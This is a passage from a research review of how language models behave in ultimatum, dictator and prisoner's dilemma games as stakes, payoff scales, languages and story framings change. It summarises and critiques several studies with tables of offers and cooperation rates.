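DeepSeek's offers to another AI fall sharply as the stakes rise, but only when it plays for itself. When the responder is a person, its offers stay at or just under half at every stake size. Gemma also offers another AI a smaller share as the amount grows when it plays for itself, but it advises a user facing an AI to offer almost nothing out of $10 and most of $10,000.

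The amount explains little of the variation in the pooled data because these opposite trends partly cancel out. Gemma's four slopes are about −15, +6, +29 and +3 points per tenfold increase in the amount. Their average, just under +6, is the pooled slope, and it describes only one of the four combinations well.

Whose money a model is dividing can affect its offer more than the amount does. Averaged over the amounts and types of responder, Llama 70B offered about 72 points less when it advised a user than when it played for itself. Advising also lowered the offers of DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the small Llama by 5 to 13 points. On average, DeepSeek offered people 27 points more than it offered AIs, while Gemma offered people 24 points less. The small Llama, GPT-5 mini and Mistral offered people 7 to 13 points more than they offered AIs.

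Llama 70B may be generous when playing for itself partly because it has no use for money. That cannot be the whole explanation, because its fitted offer to a person falls from the entire amount at $10 to about a third at $10,000. A model indifferent to money would have no reason to offer a smaller share of a larger amount.

### Responders and forgone payoffs

Araujo and Uhlig also asked each model for the smallest share that a responder should accept. DeepSeek's answer fell from about 24% of $10 to 4% of $10,000, Gemma's from 20% to 3%, and the small Llama's from 43% to 29%. GPT-5 mini would accept almost anything at every amount, and Mistral asked for nearly half. The first three models resemble the Indian villagers, who became less willing to reject a given share as the stakes rose, although DeepSeek and the small Llama gave only about half as many usable answers as Gemma.

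Llama 70B seems to be the exception, since its minimum rose from 6% to 14%. The rise comes entirely from the combination in which it played for itself against another AI, where its fitted minimum went from 2% of $10 to 53% of $10,000. In the other three combinations, the minimum fell from about 7% to roughly zero.

A model can recommend an offer that it would reject as the responder. DeepSeek recommended that users offer an AI 10% at every stake. When it responded as an AI to a person's offer, its minimum acceptable share was about 27% of $10 and 13% of $10,000.

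Araujo and Uhlig compared each proposer's payoff with the highest payoff available. They assumed that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25%, and that an AI responder accepts any offer at or above the average minimum the same model had named. With $100 and a human responder, the highest available payoff is therefore $75. A proposer who offers $50 earns $50, a third less than the maximum, while one who offers $20 or the full $100 earns nothing.

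By this measure, models that played for themselves against an AI lost from 8% of the available payoff for GPT-5 mini to 96% for Llama 70B. DeepSeek lost 100% when it advised a user facing an AI, because the minimum it set as a responder was always higher than the 10% offer it recommended. The losses were usually larger when the responder was a person.

The estimated losses against people depend heavily on the assumption that people reject offers below 25%. GPT-5 mini forwent about 60% when it played for itself against a person, mostly because its offers averaged 17% to 19% and many fell below that cutoff. With a cutoff of 15%, more of the same offers would succeed and the estimated loss would shrink. The cutoff also stays at 25% from $10 to $10,000, although people become less likely to reject a given share as the stakes grow, so the calculation may overstate the losses from low offers at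 high stakes. In the abstract of a later revision, Araujo and Uhlig no longer list forgone payoffs among the main results and instead attribute the "altruistic" offers to concern about rejection.

### Very small pies and neutral dictator prompts

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* used the smallest stakes. Gemma-7B, an older Google model, played the ultimatum game with totals of 2 to 10 units, 100 times for each total. When the prompts gave the players male or female names, offers averaged between 46% and 48% of the total.

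That is almost exactly what a player would offer by splitting each total as evenly as whole units allow. Halving the even totals and rounding down for 3, 5, 7 and 9 gives an average offer of 46%. The result suggests that Gemma-7B shared evenly when totals were very small, but it provides little evidence about the effect of stakes. The largest total is only five times the smallest, and rounding can change an offer by more than any plausible stake effect. With 3 units, for example, the offers closest to an equal split are 33% and 67%.

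Rounding is an even bigger problem for the estimate of α, which measures the responder's dislike of getting less than the proposer in the Fehr–Schmidt model. The paper reports that Gemma-7B accepted any positive offer, and estimates its α at 0.454. But a responder with that α would reject any offer below 24% of the total, and accepting 1 unit out of 10 implies an α of at most 0.125. The estimate is probably too high because a single unit is a large share of most of these totals.

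For dictators, *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) provides a contrast to the Indian instructions. The study gave eight models ten neutral wordings of the dictator game and repeated each wording ten times. It also tried eight amounts, some with 10 or 20 decimal places, and eight names for the unit. Most models tended towards an even split whatever the amount, and Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 hardly moved from it.

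Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a larger share as the amount grew, the opposite of what people tend to do. It also gave a much larger share when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. Its response to larger amounts may therefore depend more on how the sum is written than on what it is worth.

These even splits are much more generous than DeepSeek-R1's near-zero gifts under the Indian instructions and Opus 4.1's, which never exceeded about 10%. The advice to keep as much as possible is a likely reason for the gap, but the two studies also used different currencies and different versions of DeepSeek and Claude, which may also contribute.

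### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree partly because they define sharing less differently. Polachek and colleagues tested whether the average offer fell with every increase in the stakes, which is a strict test with five amounts. Araujo and Uhlig tested whether a straight line fitted to all the offers sloped downwards. By that standard, most of the models Polachek and colleagues studied also shared less as the stakes rose, though the slopes were shallow and several of the lines fit badly.

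Another part of the difference between the two studies' results comes from who was playing whom. Polachek and colleagues told every model that it was matched with "another participant", presumably a person. The closest equivalent in Araujo and Uhlig's design is a model playing for itself against a person, where the trends are also mixed. As the stake grows, the fitted offers fall for Llama 70B and Mistral, stay level for DeepSeek, rise slightly for GPT-5 mini and the small Llama, and rise more clearly for Gemma. The tendency to share less is strongest when a model plays for itself against another AI, a condition that Polachek and colleagues did not test. In that condition, the fitted offers fall for five of the six models.

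The effects of the remaining differences between the studies are harder to separate. No model appears in both. Each study includes a DeepSeek model, but one is the full R1 model and the other is a much smaller model trained to imitate it. Araujo and Uhlig asked for a rationale before the amounts, whereas Polachek and colleagues allowed only a number, so most of their models had no chance to work through the problem in writing. One prompt also included an argument for the minimum offer, while the other gave no advice. Wording alone could produce some of the gap. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) found that patterns fitted to models' choices under some wordings of a game often predict choices less accurately under another wording with the same payoffs.

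Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with newer consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini). Their offers were less extreme than those in the original experiment. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average, and none gave away most of the pie or kept nearly all of it. The models still differed in how their offers changed with the amount, but as responders, all five accepted smaller shares when the pie was larger.

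The evidence that models react to larger stakes as people do is therefore more consistent for responders than for proposers. Eight of the eleven models in these two experiments accepted smaller shares when the total was larger. As proposer, the same model can offer a smaller, larger or unchanged share as the amount grows, depending on whose money it is and who receives the offer. A test in which a model divides its own $10 with a person therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will advise a user to divide $10,000.

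## Do language models cooperate differently when prisoner's dilemma payoffs are scaled?

Multiplying the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma changes how often language models cooperate, in one case by more than 60 percentage points, but the direction of the change varies by model. In some ways the game tests scale invariance better than dividing a sum of money does. A player chooses between two actions, so rounding can't distort the choice, and there are no offers to reject, so fear of rejection can't affect it. The results still depend on how researchers present the payoffs, including the order in which a prompt lists them.

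### Three stakes in one prompt

In *Homo-silicus*, Polachek and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Japanese students cooperated much less for 400 yen than for 100. They tested four older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 400 queries, each containing three one-shot games, for 100, 200 and 400 yen, in one of four orders.

None of the models reproduced the students' decline in cooperation. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly defected at every stake. At 100 yen, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated about as often as the students did, and they cooperated slightly more often at 400 yen. If nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were usable, its test statistic (z = −3.10) implies a rise of roughly 10 percentage points.

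For GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, a game's position in the prompt mattered more than its stake. All three cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, whatever the amounts involved. GPT-3.5 Turbo's cooperation rate fell from 75–85% in the first game to 20–30% in the third in all four orders. DeepSeek-R1's results differed only slightly between orders.

An order effect like this is easy to mistake for a stake effect. For example, a model that ignores the amounts might cooperate 80% of the time in the first game, 60% in the second and 25% in the third. The table shows how often this hypothetical model would cooperate at each stake under the four orders listed in the paper's methods section.

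| Order of the amounts | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 400 | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| 400, 200, 100 | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| 200, 400, 100 | 25% | 80% | 60% |
| 100, 400, 200 | 80% | 25% | 60% |
| Average | 52.5% | 56.25% | 56.25% |

A researcher who used only the increasing order would find a steep decline, much like the students', and might conclude that the model hunts for moral bargains. The decreasing order would suggest the opposite. Even the average over all four orders rises slightly with the stake, because the 100-yen game never comes second and the 400-yen game comes second twice. Polachek and colleagues give this kind of mixing as a possible reason for the small rises they found. (Elsewhere they describe the third order as 400, 100, 200. With that order, the 100-yen and 400-yen games would occupy each position equally often, and position alone could not produce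 a difference between them.)

The researchers also tried a second wording, which described the game more briefly and called the two choices strategies A and B. GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated slightly less under this wording, but their responses to the stakes followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results changed somewhat more. The two prompts are nearly identical, so this is a mild test of framing and doesn't show that a model would behave the same way if the game had a new story or name.

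### From FAIRGAME to ten payoff scales

Showing a model only one payoff scale per game removes the order effect. Han and colleagues did this with software for running games between language models, which Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues introduced in *FAIRGAME* (2025). The researcher specifies the payoffs, the number of rounds, the model, the language and any persona instruction. In every round, the program sends each player a prompt with the rules and the record of earlier rounds, collects both choices, and adds the result to the record. In the prisoner's dilemma prompt, the scenario is a criminal interrogation, the choices are labelled Option A and Option B, and each player's goal is to keep its total penalty as low as possible.

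The table gives one player's penalties in the standard version of the game (λ = 1) and in a version with every penalty multiplied by 0.1. Lower numbers are better.

| | λ = 1, partner cooperates | λ = 1, partner defects | λ = 0.1, partner cooperates | λ = 0.1, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates (Option B) | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Player defects (Option A) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
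| Penalty avoided by defecting | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

This is the same dilemma as in the keep-or-send game, with penalties instead of gains. In the scaling experiment, the players also know that the game lasts ten rounds. A self-interested player would defect in the last round, when there is no future cooperation to protect. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A purely selfish and logical player would therefore never cooperate. Scale invariance is a weaker prediction because it allows any cooperation rate that doesn't change with λ.

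Buscemi and colleagues had already varied the penalties, but this also changed the incentives. Their "harsh" matrix raises the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5 and for mutual defection to 8, so each player's penalty is 3 lower if both cooperate than if both defect. The difference is 6 in their "mild" matrix. All four models defected more under the harsh matrix, which could be a sensible response to the smaller benefit of cooperating.

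Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested true payoff scaling in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, a forerunner of the ten-scale study. They multiplied the standard penalties by 0.1, 1 and 10 and tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese. They report more defection overall at 0.1, but the effect varied by model. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. With only three scales, it is hard to tell a trend from an odd result at one scale.

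The 2026 experiment by Han and colleagues used ten values of λ from 0.01 to 1,000, so the largest penalty in the prompt ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. Three of the five models, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, are the small, inexpensive ones in their families. The other two were Qwen3 235B and a version of Grok 4.20 without extended reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about stronger models or models that work through a problem before answering.

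Each model played against a copy of itself. The prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic, and each player's prompt included one of two personas, "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." Players never saw their partner's persona. Each model played every combination of scale, language and persona pairing ten times, which came to 2,000 games per model and a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 choices.

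### How far cooperation moved

The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative, averaged over languages and personas.

| λ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 42.7 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 42.4 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 63.7 | 68.0 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
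| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 80.0 | 77.4 | 71.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 |
| Average | 47.7 | 50.9 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 57.1 | 60.2 |

Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27.4% to 91.0%, while Claude's stayed between 37.1% and 45.2%. Ten noisy averages would differ somewhat even if λ had no effect, so Han and colleagues shuffled the λ labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated each model's range. A range as large as the real one appeared in only a handful of shuffles for Claude and in none for the other models. They also reran Gemini at four of the scales, and its rates differed from the originals by at most 3.8 points.

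Cooperation rates changed unevenly as the stakes grew. Grok cooperated 87.7% of the time at λ = 10, 65.4% at λ = 100 and 86.5% at λ = 1,000. This pattern doesn't fit a player who grows more cautious or more generous as the penalties rise, or one who ignores them.

Much of the change in cooperation rates occurs at or below λ = 1. The next table gives the gap between the highest and lowest rates, in percentage points, for scales up to and including 1 and for scales above 1.

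| | λ from 0.01 to 1 | λ from 1 to 1,000 | All ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 21 | 10 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54 | 26 | 64 |
| Average of the five models | 15 | 5 | 15 |

Most of the models shifted about twice as much in the lower part of the penalty range as in the upper part, even though penalties grow a hundredfold in the lower part and a thousandfold in the upper part. Stakes usually have a noticeable effect on people's choices when the sums are large relative to their income. A person would hardly see the difference between penalties of 0.06 and 0.6 as a change in stakes.

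The five models' average cooperation rate varies by only 15.4 points, less than the rate for Gemini, GPT or Grok individually, because the models' changes partly cancel out. Between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, for example, cooperation rose by 16.6 points for Grok, 10.2 for GPT and 1.8 for Qwen, but fell by 9.8 for Gemini and 2.8 for Claude, so the average rose by just 3.2 points. Across all ten scales, cooperation rates are negatively correlated in six of the ten pairs of models. Running more games would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't make the average describe any of the models better.

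Han and colleagues found the same thing with an analysis of variance. They calculated the cooperation rate for each of the 250 combinations of model, language and scale, then estimated how much of the variation each factor explains.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Scale, differing by model | 17.9% |
| Language, differing by model | 17.0% |
| Scale, common to all models | 5.8% |
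| Scale, differing by language | 3.6% |
| Language, common to all models | 1.5% |
| Remainder | 8.7% |

Differences in how the models respond to scale account for about three times as much variation as the effect they share. The shared effect also depends heavily on Grok. Without Grok, it falls to 0.9% of the variation and is no longer statistically significant in this analysis, although each of the other four models still responds to the payoff scale, λ. A researcher who tested only the average across models might conclude that scale hardly matters.

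The models saw one scale per game, so the closest human comparison is with people who saw a single amount. Those people's cooperation usually changed little with the size of the stakes. Claude and Qwen were fairly similar, with cooperation changing by less than 10 points over a 100,000-fold increase in payoffs. Grok cooperated far more at most of the larger scales than at the smallest, unlike either those people or the Japanese students.

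### The same scaling in different languages

The same change in payoffs can make a model cooperate more when prompted in one language and less in another. As the payoff scaling factor λ rose from 0.01 to 1, GPT's cooperation rate rose from 45% to 86% in English but fell from 75% to 55% in French. Claude's fell from 65% to 37% in French and rose from 53% to 69% in Chinese. Cooperation varied most for Grok in English, from 14% at λ = 0.01 to 100% at λ = 10, and least for Qwen in French, by about 8 points.

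These rates each come from only 40 games, so they are less certain than the averages over languages. But for all five models, the effect of λ differs between languages by much more than chance would explain.

The differences between languages shouldn't be attributed to language or culture alone, because the prompts differ slightly in meaning. Han and colleagues kept the original FAIRGAME templates, including a flaw in the Arabic and Chinese versions, which describe the numbers as penalties but contain an instruction to maximise reward.

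Reading the penalties as rewards reverses the game. Option B then gives a player 10 instead of 6 if the partner chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 if the partner chooses B. A selfish player would therefore always choose Option B, and the researchers would record it as perfectly cooperative. The mistake is easy to make, as Huynh and colleagues themselves list the penalties in the order that would apply to rewards, while still labelling Option A as defection. They also suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties in the Vietnamese games at λ = 0.1.

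The flawed wording doesn't push all the models in the same direction. Averaged over the ten scales, GPT and Grok cooperated least in Arabic and Chinese, whereas Claude cooperated most in Chinese and Gemini most in Arabic. The wording also can't explain the whole scale effect, because four of the five models had their largest range in English, where the instruction is to seek the lowest penalty. (Claude's largest range was in French.) However, because of the flawed wording, a high cooperation rate in the Arabic or Chinese games may not indicate a willingness to cooperate.

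### When "selfish" players cooperate more

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty in the prompt is above 1, all five models cooperated more often when the persona instruction was "You are selfish" than when it was "You are cooperative."

The next table compares λ = 0.1 with λ = 0.25, where some penalties first exceed 1. Half of the players had each persona line, so the rates can be calculated from the averages and persona gaps that Han and colleagues report.

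| | λ = 0.1, "cooperative" | λ = 0.1, "selfish" | λ = 0.25, "cooperative" | λ = 0.25, "selfish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 50% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 49% | 59% | 65% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 98% | 93% | 81% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3% | 96% | 5% | 86% |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 65% | 68% | 95% |

Claude and Gemini reversed between these two scales, and at every larger scale they cooperated more under the cooperative line, as one would expect. On average, the instruction made little difference to GPT from λ = 0.25 upward. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish line at all ten scales. Overall, Qwen cooperated about 80% of the time when told it was selfish and 7% when told it was cooperative.

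The reversal also shows that Claude's cooperation rate is much less stable than its narrow overall range suggests. The average barely changed between λ = 0.1 (37.9%) and λ = 0.25 (37.1%) because the two groups of players almost exactly swapped cooperation rates. Among players with the cooperative line, Claude's rate was about 26% at λ = 0.1 and about 57% at λ = 2, a range of 31 points compared with 8 overall.

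The result doesn't hold for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the researchers report separately because its provider had labelled it a preview that might change. It cooperated at least 55 points more under the cooperative line at every scale. It was also the model least affected by λ overall, with a range of 7.2 points.

The story in the prompt may explain part of the inversion in Qwen and Grok. A suspect who "cooperates" could be helping a partner in crime or the interrogators, and in talk about police interviews the word often means helping the interrogators. Han and colleagues consider this the most likely reading, though they don't test it. Misreading penalties as rewards would produce a similar inversion, since a selfish player would then choose Option B. The researchers checked that their software recorded the penalties correctly, but this doesn't show that the models understood them. The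 story and the goal stay the same at every scale, so neither explanation alone accounts for the reversal in Claude and Gemini.

Every player had one of these two persona lines, so the experiment doesn't measure how the models respond to λ without one. The main cooperation rates are averages over two opposite instructions whose effects depend strongly on the scale. A model with no persona line might or might not be steadier than these results suggest. A persona line used to steer a model may work in a test with penalties of 2, 6 and 10 but have the opposite effect when the same penalties appear as 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

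### Play over ten rounds

Cooperation rates differed across the ten scales even in the first round, when a player had seen only the instructions and the penalties. The first-round rate varied by 76 percentage points for Grok, 37 for Gemini, 31 for GPT, 18 for Claude and 5 for Qwen. For every model except Qwen, the rate varied more in the first round than in the remaining nine. This is evidence against the scale effect coming mainly from players reacting to each other, which can amplify a small first-round difference. First-round rates are noisier, which inflates their range somewhat, but an effect as large as Grok's was clearly present from the start.

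After the first round, the players' choices depended more on their own previous choice than on their partner's. Grok's probability of cooperating was about 69 percentage points higher if it had cooperated in the previous round than if it had defected, but only 19 points higher if its partner had cooperated. For Claude, the two differences were nearly equal, at 29 and 24 points. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Some of this persistence is probably due to the persona line, which stays the same for all ten rounds and favours the same choice each time.

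Han and colleagues also compared each player's ten choices with four simple strategies from the theory of repeated games:

- always cooperate;
- always defect;
- tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move;
- win-stay, lose-shift, which starts by cooperating, repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

Most games did not fit any single strategy exactly. Gemini and Qwen followed the closest strategy less consistently as the payoffs grew. Gemini departed from it in an average of 0.5 rounds out of ten at λ = 0.01 and 1.4 at λ = 1,000, and Qwen's average rose from 0.3 to 1.1. Grok's fell from 0.9 to 0.4 as it moved from frequent defection to nearly constant cooperation.

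The share of games that match exactly one strategy is harder to interpret. It fell for Grok too, from 45% at the two smallest scales to 17% at the others, even though its play moved closer to the simple strategies. If both players cooperate throughout, their choices fit three of the four strategies equally well, so more mutual cooperation means fewer games with a unique match. The tit for tat labels are even harder to interpret, because a classifier assigned about 95% of them to games that no strategy matched exactly. An increase in that label therefore doesn't mean a model had started to reciprocate.

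Theory does predict that λ will matter in one standard setting. In some evolutionary models, players copy others who have earned more, and a larger difference in payoffs makes copying more likely, so multiplying the payoffs strengthens the advantage of defectors. Han and colleagues calculated that, among the four strategies, the long-run share of permanent defectors rises from 27% at λ = 0.01 to practically 100% at λ = 100. Among the language models, however, the share of players whose choices most resembled permanent defection fell from 44% at the smallest scale to 28% at the largest, mainly because of GPT and Grok. The language models in this experiment never copied more successful players, so the comparison can't refute the evolutionary theory, but the theory doesn't readily explain their choices either.

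### A version without numbers

All of these prompts stated the outcomes as numbers, so the experiment can't show how often the models would cooperate if the prompts only ranked the outcomes. Han and colleagues propose testing prompts without numbers, which would state, for example, that a player who defects alone receives the best possible outcome. The cooperation rate with those prompts would be a baseline for judging whether small numbers reduce cooperation, large numbers increase it, or numbers of any size change it.

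Buscemi and colleagues similarly turned the game into a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with consequences such as starvation in place of numerical penalties. They say cooperation remained high, as in the numerical games, but they don't report the rates, and elsewhere they describe the numerical games as mostly favouring defection. The new version also changed the story and removed the numbers together, so even a clear difference would not have shown which change caused it.

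## How much does the story around a game change what models choose?

Changing the story around a game can make a model that nearly always cooperates defect most of the time, even when researchers intend the payoffs to be the same. In one experiment, GPT-4o cooperated with allies 98% of the time in one setting and 37% in another. Changing only a label or a few words has had smaller and less consistent effects. It is hard to say how many of these shifts are mistakes, because a story often contains information that a sensible player would use.

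### Four games under five stories

To separate the effect of a story from the effect of the payoffs, researchers have to vary the two independently. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, did this with three models that are now several generations old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. (They published a revised version as *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024).)

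In the five stories, two countries met at a summit, two chief executives held a meeting, two industry leaders chose between environmental policies, two teammates who both wanted a promotion chose between projects, and two friends chose between codes of conduct. In each story, the model played one of the parts and was told that the players could not communicate and would face the decision only once. A second message listed the payoffs in points for two options, always called C and D. The table shows the points a player earns in each game.

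| | Both choose C | Player C, other D | Player D, other C | Both choose D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

All four games use the same payoff numbers but arrange them differently, which changes the best choice. D always earns more in the prisoner's dilemma, and C always earns more in Prisoner's Delight. In Snowdrift the best reply is the opposite of the other player's choice, and in Stag Hunt it is the same choice. A model is responding to the payoffs if its choices differ between games under one story, and to the story if they differ between stories in one game. Each model faced all 20 combinations of game and story 300 times, making 6,000 decisions.

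GPT-4 followed the payoffs most closely. In most combinations of game and story, it either always cooperated or always defected. It generally cooperated in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight and defected in the other two games. This isn't strong evidence of strategic reasoning, because a simple rule like "pick the letter that can earn 10 points" would produce the same pattern. In the story about friends, however, GPT-4 always cooperated, whatever the game.

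GPT-3.5 defected most of the time in every game, including Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating earns more for both players. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain a choice, it wrote that 2 points was more than 3. LLaMa-2's choices depended on both the game and the story. In three of the five stories, it cooperated at a different rate in each game, most in Prisoner's Delight and least in the prisoner's dilemma.

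The researchers measured the two influences with dominance analysis, which estimates how much each game and each story improves a regression's predictions of a model's choices. These scores add up to the regression's overall fit, which ranges from 0 (no predictive power) to 1 (perfect prediction). The next table adds up the scores in the 2023 version.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
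| Four games together | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Five stories together | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Overall fit | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Lorè and Heydari describe GPT-3.5 as highly sensitive to context. The story mattered about four times as much as the game, but the two together predict very little of what GPT-3.5 did. They also conclude that the game mattered more than the story for LLaMa-2, but they compared the average score of a game with the average score of a story, and there are more stories than games. The total scores for games and stories are almost equal. For GPT-4, the story about friends accounts for about two-thirds of the stories' total.

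### From points to everyday scenarios

Even with a story attached, a list of points makes a prompt look like a textbook exercise. In an early attempt to leave the abstract form behind, Chan and colleagues built everyday scenarios without numerical payoffs. They found numbers awkward to turn into stories, so they split the prisoner's dilemma into three requirements:

- both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
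- each side prefers to defect, whatever the other does;
- one side's gain from defecting comes at the other's expense.

Writers had to explain how their scenario met each requirement and why the two sides would never deal with each other again. For example, in a scenario about a civil war between the east and west coasts of the United States, the two sides would have no further dealings because the federal government would enforce a permanent armistice.

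The researchers accepted 58% of the prisoner's dilemmas that people wrote, even though they could edit the text first. They kept 786 scenarios across all their games and used them to test GPT-3 and another model, UnifiedQA. Larger versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions tended to choose options that could be considered cooperative, while size made little difference to the other models. The scenarios were hard to write and check, so the collection is more useful as a lesson in method than as a measurement of cooperation.

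Robinson and Burden (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to write the stories for *Framing the Game*. They gave it a prisoner's dilemma payoff matrix and asked for stories that followed the matrix without stating it. Each story combined one of ten topics (such as business or sport), a real or imaginary world, and characters who were allies, enemies or neutral. Llama wrote 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations, in batches of ten, and they showed it one-line summaries of its earlier stories to keep it from repeating itself.

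GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 itself then played a character in each of the 6,000 stories and chose between Decision A and Decision B. Their instructions were to consider only the situation described and ignore any future consequences. The table shows how often they cooperated, with a selection of the topics.

| | Llama 3.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 54% | 65% | 72% |
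| Neutral | 49% | 53% | 61% |
| Enemies | 40% | about 47% | 44% |
| Real world | 47% | 53% | 59% |
| Imaginary world | 48% | 57% | 59% |
| 21st-century global politics | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| Business | 54% | 63% | 67% |
| US business | 30% | 38% | 43% |
| Sporting events | 26% | 44% | 50% |

(The figure for Claude and enemies follows from its other averages.)

A story's topic affected cooperation at least as much as the relationship between its characters. For Llama, cooperation differed by 49 percentage points between the most and least cooperative topics, and by 14 points between allies and enemies. The corresponding gaps were 36 and about 18 points for Claude, and 28 points for both comparisons for GPT-4o. Robinson and Burden tentatively suggest that the models cooperated so often in stories about 21st-century politics because many of them involved idealistic joint projects, whose sentiments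 resemble those that developers reward in training.

The models also agreed with each other more on some topics than on others. All three made the same choice 88% of the time in stories about allies in 21st-century global politics, but only 43% of the time in the equivalent 20th-century stories, mainly because Llama defected more than the others.

### One payoff matrix in two settings

The stories all came from the matrix below, which lists one player's payoffs.

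| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 2 more points if the partner cooperates and 1 more if the partner defects. But suppose the player values each of the partner's points at w of her own. Cooperating gives a cooperative partner 3 points instead of 0, which is worth giving up 2 points if w is above 2/3. It gives a defecting partner 5 points instead of 1, which is worth giving up 1 point if w is above 1/4. So a player with w above 2/3 should always cooperate, and one with w below 1/4 should always defect. In between, the right choice depends on what she expects the partner to do.

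A story about allies might reasonably raise w, and one about enemies might lower it. So the 28-point gap between GPT-4o's cooperation with allies and with enemies could be a consistent response to the characters' relationship.

Whether the world is real or imaginary is harder to justify as a reason to choose differently, because the payoff matrix and the alliance were supposed to be the same in both settings. When allies faced a decision in the real politics of the fifth century, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time, compared with 37% in an imaginary world. The other two models showed similar drops. World type seems irrelevant in the overall averages only because other combinations of topic and relationship offset drops like this one.

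One possible explanation is that a real alliance has a known history, so a model may have chosen what the actual allies did. Another is that the stories differed in more than their setting. Llama wrote a separate set of 100 stories for each combination, and it may have given the characters different kinds of actions to choose from in the two worlds.

The stories also didn't always preserve the game. In one published example, the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden decide whether to endorse a candidate in the 2020 US presidential election, and endorsing counts as cooperation. The story describes the backlash against a leader who endorses alone, but not what the other leader gains by staying neutral. Without that gain, a selfish leader who expects the other to endorse has good reason to endorse too. Another story, about Apple and Google, includes the numbers 3, 0, 5 and 1 as "happiness"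 levels, although Llama was told to leave them out. If Llama described the gain from defecting more clearly in some settings than in others, part of the variation in cooperation reflects its writing rather than the models' response to context.

### How predictable the shifts were

Robinson and Burden trained a classifier to predict each choice from four facts: the topic, the type of world, the relationship, and whether the cooperative option was A or B. It correctly predicted 74% of Llama's choices, 71% of Claude's and 70% of GPT-4o's. Always guessing each model's more common choice would have been right about 52%, 55% and 59% of the time.

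The researchers also report Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual choice. Compared with always predicting each model's average cooperation rate, the classifier reduced this error by roughly a third for Llama, a quarter for Claude and a fifth for GPT-4o. These reductions are a reasonable estimate of how much of the variation in choices the four facts explain. A second classifier used a numerical summary of each story's full text and did somewhat better, with an accuracy of 82% for Llama.

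Robinson and Burden call the shifts largely predictable, which seems slightly overstated. A developer who knew the topic, the world and the relationship could predict a model's average behaviour in that setting, but would still be wrong about more than a quarter of its individual choices.

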